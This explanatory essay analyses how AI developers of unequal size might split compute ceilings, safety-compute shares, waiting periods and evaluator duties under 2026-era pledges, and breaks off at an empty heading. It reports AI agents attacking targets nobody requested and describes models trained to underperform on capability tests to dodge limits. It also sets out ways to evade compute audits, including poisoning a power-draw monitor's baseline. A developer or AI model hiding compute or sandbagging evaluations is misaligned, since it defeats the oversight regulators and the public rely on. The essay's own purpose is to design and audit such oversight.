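# How AI developers of unequal size can divide compute limits and safety commitments in a joint pledge

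## What AI developers have pledged together, and how unequal they are

In a joint pledge on AI development, several companies, or the states that host them, promise together to limit how fast they improve their AI models or to do a set amount of safety work. During 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and companies and governments signed two texts on AI safety within six weeks of each other. The members of such a pledge differ enormously in size, so someone has to decide how much each gives up.

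Suppose three companies use 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power a year to develop better models, and they agree that the total should fall from 100 units to 80. If each gives up the same percentage, they end at 48, 24 and 8. If each gives up the same amount, a little under seven units, the smallest company loses two-thirds of its computing power and probably stops competing. If they adopt the same ceiling for everybody, it has to be 40, and the largest company makes the entire cut. The companies will care which rule they adopt, and a company that expects to double in size next year will dislike all of them more than one that expects to stay the same size.

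### Why divide compute

Compute is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Developers use compute for training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model. Frontier models are the few most capable models at any given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them.

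A pledge to slow the frontier applies to capabilities compute, the compute a developer uses to make future models more capable. This can include inference as well as training, because a developer can run a finished model to write code and carry out experiments for its successor.

A limit on compute stands in for a limit on capability, meaning what a model can do. People worry about capability, and a pledge could in principle limit it directly, but it has no unit. Developers judge it by test scores, which they learn only after training the model, and a company cannot give a tenth of its model's capability to another and keep the rest. Compute can be measured in chip-hours and divided between companies. Chip-hours come from physical machines that someone has bought and that use electricity. A company can plan its use of them a year ahead, and another company could use the hours it gives up.

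Compute is a useful stand-in because more of it tends to produce more capable models. Researchers call the regularities behind this scaling laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they have over a decade of evidence for these laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an obvious interest in the subject. In a paper on how the United States and China might stand in 2028, it called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

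Compute and capability are only loosely related, though. According to an analysis that Anthropic cited and The Decoder reported, the Chinese company Huawei will reach only 4 per cent of the aggregate compute capacity of the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers are still close to the frontier. Anthropic attributed this partly to smuggled chips and partly to Chinese developers using American compute in data centres abroad. If that is right, some of the mismatch is a counting error, since Chinese developers use more compute than Huawei makes. Some of it would probably remain even if all compute were counted correctly, because better methods get more capability out of the same chip-hours, and a limit on chip-hours does not restrict those methods.

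### The pledges of 2024 and 2026

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that defined an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Such a threshold can limit what a company does, but each company chose its own and did not have to relate it to other companies' thresholds or to its own size.

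In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they proposed no limits for their employers.

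The heads of four AI companies made public statements on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The other three all endorsed Amodei's essay, so anything the four agreed on must be in it.

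In that essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He then proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
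2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step would require a division among companies, but Amodei gave no figure for any of them. The closest he came to a target was an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Everybody would share that benefit, but the essay does not specify who would bear the burden. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives more detail on the third step. Amodei ranked possible deals between states by difficulty, from a ban on narrow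 and obviously dangerous uses, through testing before release, up to a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that set numerical caps on missiles.

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI) with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord. Under it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and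 best practices.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord does not limit anyone's compute or specify an amount of safety work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised them before.

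All six companies take on the same duties, but the burden is unequal. A board committee and an external auditor are a heavier burden for a small firm than for a very large one, and any common duty adds the least work for a company that already performs it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised this last point about Amodei's plan twelve days earlier, objecting that the government would be imposing on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already had in place. Karpf also doubted that resident evaluators would work without government backing, since bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent, are only there because the government requires it.

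The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that day's signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn) and four civil-society bodies. The call remained open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the call and the White House accord.

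The published texts also differ slightly. In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version has the same sentence but omits "verification", the only item on the list that a numerical pledge would require.

Developers who signed the call promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to work on safety governance with "adequate resources", but nobody has specified an amount. The call divides responsibility among all actors "based on their role in this ecosystem". The roles are policy maker, researcher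 and developer, so a developer with a hundred times the compute of another has the same role and the same duties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

So none of these pledges holds its members to a numerical limit, apart from any thresholds the Seoul signatories wrote for themselves. The figures that came out in the autumn bind only Anthropic, which chose them. One is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate this offer was.

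### How unequal the members are

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 per cent. All the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's single cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major concentrations of AI chips in operation.

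An equal percentage cut would not change the ratio between the United States' compute and the European Union's. If their shares are 75 and 5 per cent and both cut their compute by a fifth, the United States would give up three times the Union's original total and still have fifteen times as much as the Union.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds roughly a quarter of global AI computing power, about as much as all countries outside the United States host combined. Google did not sign the Paris Call. The governments that did sign host at most a quarter of the world's high-performance compute, and in practice much less, because that quarter also includes China's share.

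These figures are not directly comparable. The country percentages are based on where the chips are, and Google's figure is based on who holds them. They all cover compute for every purpose. A company with a quarter of the world's total may use most of it to serve customers, so its share of capabilities compute could be well above or below a quarter. The New Carlisle cluster could add to either Amazon's or Anthropic's total, depending on the counting rule. The figures would need correcting before they could be used to set limits, but no plausible correction would make the members equal.

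### Pledges among companies and pledges among states

A company's pledge can limit its own chips in any country, but it does not bind rivals that stay out. A state that accepts a national limit can bind every developer on its territory by law, including those that never wanted a pledge. Governments then have to divide the burden twice, first among themselves and then each among its own companies. For the United States, the second division might well be harder. It would be a single member with about three-quarters of the compute, and it would have to split its total among at least Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. A small member might have one notable developer or none.

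A pledge could count OpenAI's Stargate data centre project in the United Arab Emirates against either the Emirates or the United States. If limits apply by territory and the Emirates stay outside the pledge, American companies gain a reason to build there. Economists use the term leakage for restricted activity moving to places that the pledge does not cover. Building in the Emirates would not take long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate about 22 months from approval to running chips there, before any delay from the war in the region, compared with 24 in the United States.

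The 2026 texts fall somewhere between a pledge among companies and a pledge among states that binds their companies. Trump signed the White House accord, but it imposes no legal duty, so it is still a pledge among companies. In the Paris Call, governments and companies commit to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. This is closer to a pledge among states, but each state picks its own standards.

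Amodei wanted both forms, because companies in democracies can slow down together only by as much as their lead over China allows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this lead is far too short and an agreement between states is likely necessary. President Trump has shown little interest in one. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues reported that within a week Trump was asking why he would want to do anything when America was leading.

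### Competition law

Companies that divide a compute limit among themselves risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. An agreement among rivals to produce less is a textbook violation, because customers pay more and get less. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, sets production quotas, but its members are sovereign states. A schedule that allotted each AI company a number of chip-hours for capability research would set similar quotas for companies. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that the companies would reach such an agreement, because their executives compete fiercely and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to take part.

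Good motives are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei was evidently aware of the problem, since his essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

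That sequence is the basis of *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a class action that four subscribers to AI chatbots filed in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, that asking for a waiver proves the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

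The plaintiffs still have to persuade a court that three approving posts about an essay amount to an agreement, which is harder because the essay sets no limits for individual companies. A signed table of limits would make an agreement much easier to prove. This may be part of why the 2026 pledges contain duties to test, audit and report but no quantities, though the companies could equally have failed to agree on quantities, or never tried.

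Whether Congress should grant an exemption is disputed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for one a ruse. Without an exemption, regulators could still publish guidance on what rivals may discuss, which could make it safer for them to compare test methods or share incident reports. It is much less clear that guidance could protect an agreement on how much compute each company may use. A statute could set those limits instead, and a company that complied would not be making an agreement with its rivals.

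## What is counted against each member, and how it is audited

A numerical limit needs a unit that outsiders can check, whether companies agree on the limit or a legislature imposes it. The proposals of late 2026 use four units. A pledge can set a minimum share of compute that each member must use for safety research, or a maximum share that it may use for capabilities. It can also make members wait before using a new model in their own research, or set duties such as testing models and admitting outside evaluators. The choice of unit partly determines how the burden is divided among members, because the same rule can be much harder for a small developer to meet than for a large one, or the reverse.

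### A minimum share for safety research

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

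OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute would have been hard to enforce even if anyone had tried. The fifth was based on the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's compute grows tenfold in four years, a fifth of the original amount is only 2 per cent of the final amount. The wording also left unclear whether OpenAI had promised a fifth every year or a fifth in total over four years, and the first is four times as much as the second. Outsiders also had no access to the accounts.

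The joint pledges of 2026 contain no comparable figure. Anthropic moved over 100 staff to safety work in November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, but this doesn't show how much compute those staff get. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers promise to use a quarter of their compute for safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The post takes the quarter from the share of construction costs that nuclear plants often devote to safety. That seems a weak basis for a figure about AI, but an advantage of tying the trigger to capability is that companies could accept it before they have to give up any compute.

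The main way to evade a safety share is to relabel capability experiments as safety research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the summer of 2026, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require frontier companies to use perhaps 25 per cent of their compute for safety research and 70 per cent for serving outside customers. The group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, because the company knows much more about the work and most research is probably a mixture. Auditors would instead check whether the company has published the results and the code. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

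Companies would keep their best production code out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models people use. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would exempt code that reveals a model's design from publication, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to produce more safety than capability.

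The burden is probably heaviest for the leading developer, because it has the most to give away. A small developer gives up the same percentage but can read everything the large ones publish.

A safety share need not slow capability research, because a company can take the compute from its customers instead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Taking safety compute only from customers, and doing most of the safety work early, cuts this to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the customer-only policy cuts it to 14. These results depend on how quickly safety compute reduces risk, which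 nobody knows. Gan also found that committing to a share before the technology is known does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capabilities, as it usually would if companies relabelled capability research as safety work.

### A maximum share for capabilities compute

The most detailed audit plan is for a ceiling on capabilities compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then shift compute from capability research to customers and safety. The cap they analyse is 15 per cent of each company's compute, so it does not limit the total that all companies use.

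The audit starts with each company's log of every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also records the owner, the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs and agents that it started. For customer work, it records the account, the model, the amount of text, whether any of that text goes into training, and normally the transcript. Under some customers' contracts, the developer stores no transcripts, so an auditor would have to classify their work without reading it.

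Next the company converts all its chip-hours into hours on one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100, because an hour on a new chip can be worth several on an old one. Suppose a company owns a hundred old chips and a hundred new ones, each really worth 2.5 old ones. If it declares that each new chip is worth only 2 and runs all its capability research on the new chips, it can report using 15 per cent of its compute for that research when the true share is 16 per cent. The gain is modest, and Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios, so two companies with the same chip could not easily declare different values for it. A company that designs its own chips could not be checked this way, because no other company would be declaring a value for the same chip.

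The hard part is classifying jobs, which AI systems and human reviewers sort into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also serves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running finished models to help with any of these. They admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely, but they think this matters little as long as work on the permitted side cannot greatly improve capabilities.

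A strict boundary makes relabelling harder, but it also discourages some useful research. If a method makes models both safer and more capable, developing it uses up the company's allowance like ordinary capability research, so a company near its ceiling has a reason to drop it. The AI Futures Project's publication rule avoids this problem, but it requires the company to give away the results.

The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips, broken equipment and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the finished accounts with the following made-up figures, which are percentages of all compute and assume a ceiling of 20 per cent.

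| Use | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer work reused for training | 2 | 1 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capability research and training | 64 | 19 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Customer work that the company reuses for training counts towards the ceiling, so the capabilities total falls from 66 per cent to 20.

A third-party auditor then verifies the accounts. Dean and Larsen think the plain version of their method is not robust enough for a real slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, an audit could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure. That could mean six percentage points of all compute, in which case a company that reports 15 per cent, its ceiling, could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the limit. If it means 6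 per cent of the reported figure, the true number is below 16 per cent.

The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Along with the allocation, it discloses its method, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. It also describes about thirty projects from outside the capabilities category, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 law already requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check their own companies much more carefully if they might be liable for a false figure.

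A percentage ceiling is easier on a company with many customers, which can move its chips to paying work. A young research company with few customers may have to rent its chips out or leave them idle. The ceiling is also harder on small developers because training a competitive model takes about as many chips for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose the ceiling is 15% and one training run needs 10,000 chips for a year. A developer with a million chips can use 150,000 of them for capabilities, and one with 100,000 chips can use 15,000. The run leaves the large developer 140,000 chips for experiments and the small one 5,000, so a ten-to-one advantage in total chips becomes a 28-to-one advantage in chips for experiments.

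### Relabelled and hidden compute

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes two things an auditor has to establish: that the compute the auditor can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute.

Dean and Larsen mark seven points at which a company could attack their procedure. Two worry them most because they can happen without anybody deciding to lie. The first is misclassified capabilities work, since a team that needs chips will describe its project in terms that get it chips, and a reviewer under pressure will give it the benefit of the doubt. The second is external compute, meaning capabilities work done on chips outside the company's accounts. A developer could pay another firm to generate training data or grade a model's attempts at a task. The AI Futures Project would ban purchases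 of AI-generated data for this reason, along with training on customers' data.

The same rate of relabelling hides much more at a large developer. Take the two developers again:

- 5 per cent of 1,000,000 chips = 50,000 hidden chips
- 5 per cent of 100,000 chips = 5,000 hidden chips

Both developers exceed the 15 per cent ceiling by the same proportion, a third, but the large developer's hidden chips amount to more than three times the 15,000 that the small developer is allowed to use for capabilities. An auditor who allows every company the same percentage of error therefore lets the largest one hide more capabilities work than a smaller rival is allowed to do in total.

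The thirty sampled projects offer some protection. If mislabelled work makes up a twentieth of the research outside the capabilities category, thirty random draws will miss it altogether about one time in five. Three disclosures in a row, each with a fresh sample, will miss it about one time in a hundred. These odds are the same for large and small companies. But they only measure the chance that a mislabelled project appears on the list, and somebody still has to recognise it from a description the company wrote.

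Physical measurements could help detect compute that is missing from the logs or misdescribed in them. A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model, runs a trained one (inference) or stands idle. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a coil around the supply line. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

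The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if that rate held for each of 100,000 chips, the auditor would get over 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips. The method also depends on the operator running only permitted work during the initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm when it happens later.

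Kimpson's monitor separates training from inference, but Dean and Larsen's ceiling also covers inference used for capability research. Current measurements could expose a training run on chips that the company reported as idle or as serving customers, but auditors could not use them to determine whether a model was answering a customer or designing its successor. Auditors need the company's logs and people inside the company to determine that. The AI Futures Project thinks that employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough on their own if the government were willing to punish cheating harshly.

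### How much delay a ceiling buys

Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimates that a 15 per cent ceiling starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The intelligence explosion is the period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough, and they think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking control. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

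The estimate also depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems. If a ceiling cuts capabilities compute from 66 per cent of the total to 15 and labour stays the same, progress falls to

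(15/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51

of its former speed. What would have taken one year then takes two. So the formula gives a delay of about a year if a year of full-speed work remained when the ceiling began. If only six months of work remained, the delay would be about six months, which is an argument for starting early.

The ceiling would probably reduce research labour too, because AI systems do a growing part of the research and run on the chips it limits. If AI systems did all the research and their labour shrank in proportion to their compute, progress would fall to 15/66, or 23 per cent, of its former speed. However, a company can double its allowance under a percentage ceiling by doubling its total compute.

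The evaluation group METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute accounts for part of the acceleration. If that is right, limits on research compute would work better than they would if METR's figure were correct. Safety work would still improve capabilities somewhat. When the AI Futures Project modelled its own proposal, it assumed that a 25 per cent safety share would benefit capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute.

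### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits when a developer may use a new model, however much compute the developer has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made such a speed limit one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, so a ban on all such use would be far too broad. Amodei suggested that the law bar developers from using significantly more capable models to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a qualified agency lengthen the period.

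Amodei calls Anthropic's own 14-day wait an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

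However, a training delay slows a company by less than the length of the delay if research continues in the meantime. Researchers keep finding better methods, and the company applies them all at once when the training run starts. Lifland calls this a software overhang. Rivals can also steal the methods before the company uses them.

Häggström objected to the 14-day wait. He supposed that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits would then postpone that point by 84 days. He acknowledged that this estimate is generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits. In practice the previous model would continue the research. If it were 80 per cent as useful as the new one, each wait would delay progress by about three days, and all six by about 17. If there were no progress during the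 waits, six waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the point by 12 to 18 months.

Häggström's larger complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever the others do. Amodei believes developers can make AI safe, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He also thinks Anthropic influences other companies more when it leads, because they copy its safety practices, partly to compete for staff. A company with a lead of only a few months could lose most of it by waiting 90 days alone.

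These reasons are stronger against stopping for good than against waiting a month instead of two weeks. The argument about China is also weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods and would slow down too if the Americans did. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American development halted altogether. Neither point would keep Anthropic from falling behind OpenAI or Google, but a joint waiting period would.

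A developer has several ways around a waiting period. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, so on a literal reading a company could use a half-trained version while training continues. It could use a rival's new model, or let an outside firm do research with its own new model and send back the results. It could also run the model on chips that the auditor does not know about. Lifland therefore argues that even a waiting period needs an audit of all of a company's compute, although the rule does not mention compute.

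Cryptography could cover part of this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. A company could use such proofs to show that its research agents ran on last year's model, but not that no other agents were running elsewhere.

Waiting periods hurt the leader most, because a company loses more by waiting if it relies heavily on AI for its research and makes large advances with each model. A company whose newest model is mediocre loses little, and a small developer might even gain. If the leader may sell its new model during the wait, a rival not bound by the rule can use it for research from the first day, while the leader still cannot.

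Waiting periods and ceilings also take effect at different times. A constant ceiling on capabilities compute provides most of its extra time early, when capabilities are still fairly low, as the AI Futures Project concedes of its own compute limits. A waiting period has little effect while people still do most of the research, and more as models take over that work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged ceilings about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

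A California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines both limits. Senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026, with the percentage and the length of the wait left blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but found many gaps. It covers only developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. This exempts small companies, but it also lets large ones hand research to exempt startups. Models below 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits, and methods are improving so fast that a new model of that size could probably outperform the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. Each developer may also choose how to count its operations, and those with a wider mix of chips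 have more room to choose a method that favors them. Both limits would start in April 2027, but the bill requires no independent check of the compute figures until October 2028.

### Testing and outside evaluators

Duties such as testing have no natural quantity, so they are counted as done or not done, and the easiest way to evade them is to do them badly. For example, a company that wanted to avoid stricter limits could train its models to score poorly on tests of AI research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by briefly training the model on such tasks, which tends to bring out the hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deception.

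Auditors can only do this with enough access. With the least access, they see only what the public sees, or they send the company questions and tests to run. METR has had employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Embedded evaluators go further and work inside the company, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators are also useful for auditing the other three units, because they can ask why a project labeled as safety work needs so many chips, or which model an agent is running on.

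Requiring every member to host the same number of evaluators favours large companies in two ways. If each must admit a team of twenty, a developer with 100,000 chips has one evaluator for every 5,000 chips, and a developer with a million has one for every 50,000. The small company carries ten times the burden for its size. The large one also gets a tenth of the scrutiny per chip, even though relabelling 5 per cent of its compute would hide ten times as much. A pledge could avoid this by scaling the team to the number of chips or jobs it has to check.

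The AI Futures Project would eventually replace fixed duties with a limit on risk. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would hold each company below a threshold, for example 1 per cent a month. The limit would mainly affect whoever has the most dangerous models, and companies could meet it by working more safely instead of more slowly. But the result depends on the assessors' judgement, so a breach would be much harder to establish than a breach of a compute limit. The group warns that a government could use such assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that nobody could prove the bias.

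## Fixed shares for each member

Once members have agreed on a unit and a way to audit it, they must decide how many units each gets. The simplest method is to give every member a fixed share, a limit or duty that it cannot pass on to anyone else. Governments have done this for decades with greenhouse gases and military spending. The European Union has divided greenhouse gas limits among its members more than once, the first time when Germany emitted over ninety times as much as Luxembourg.

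### Five sharing rules

In the formulas below, x is the compute a member uses in the baseline period, X is the sum of x over all members, and C is the cap on all members' combined use.

| Rule | A member's limit | Principle | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ceiling | L for everybody | Nobody should exceed a dangerous level | Members below L |
| Same percentage | x × C/X | Everybody makes the same relative effort | Large members, which keep their lead |
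| Past use | C × h/H | Established users may carry on | Whoever grew early |
| Ability to pay | x × (1 − k × y) | The rich can spare more | Poor members |
| Duty above a threshold | x − r × max(0, x − T) | Small members do less harm and have less to spare | Members below T or just above it |

Here h is a member's use in some earlier period, and H is the sum of h over all members. For ability to pay, y is a measure of wealth, such as a state's GDP per head. The constant k makes the limits add up to C, so k = (X − C) / (sum of x × y). In the last rule, T is the threshold and r is the fraction of the excess that a member must give up.

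Under a common ceiling, the companies' total compute can still grow. A ceiling of 40 units initially cuts the total for the three companies with 60, 30 and 10 units from 100 to 80, but the two smaller ones may then grow to 40 each, raising the total to 120. Guaranteeing a total of at most 80 would require a ceiling of 26.7, and the middle company would have to cut too. A common ceiling therefore suits members who worry more about one very large training run than about the total.

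The "same percentage" and "past use" formulas are identical if h is last year's use. In practice, a rule based on past use tends to freeze the shares for years, and a company that did not exist in the earlier period gets nothing because its h is zero.

Ability to pay is much easier to define for states than for companies. GDP per head separates wealth from size, so tiny Luxembourg counts as rich and has to make a deep cut. The nearest equivalent for a company might be revenue per chip-hour. But an AI developer can lose money on every chip and still raise billions from investors, so its revenue may be a poor measure of what it can afford. Its market value would be a better measure, but it can change by a third in a month.

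The effect of a threshold depends heavily on whether the duty applies to everything a member has or only to the part above T. Suppose developers with more than 100,000 chips must devote a quarter of them to safety research. If the duty applies to all their chips, a developer that buys its 100,001st chip must devote about 25,000 chips to safety research, so it will put the new chip in a subsidiary to stay under the threshold. If the duty applies only to the excess, as in the table, each extra chip adds only a quarter of a chip to the duty. A developer with 200,000 chips then devotes an eighth of its compute to safety research, and one with a million devotes 22.5 per cent.

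### The baseline year

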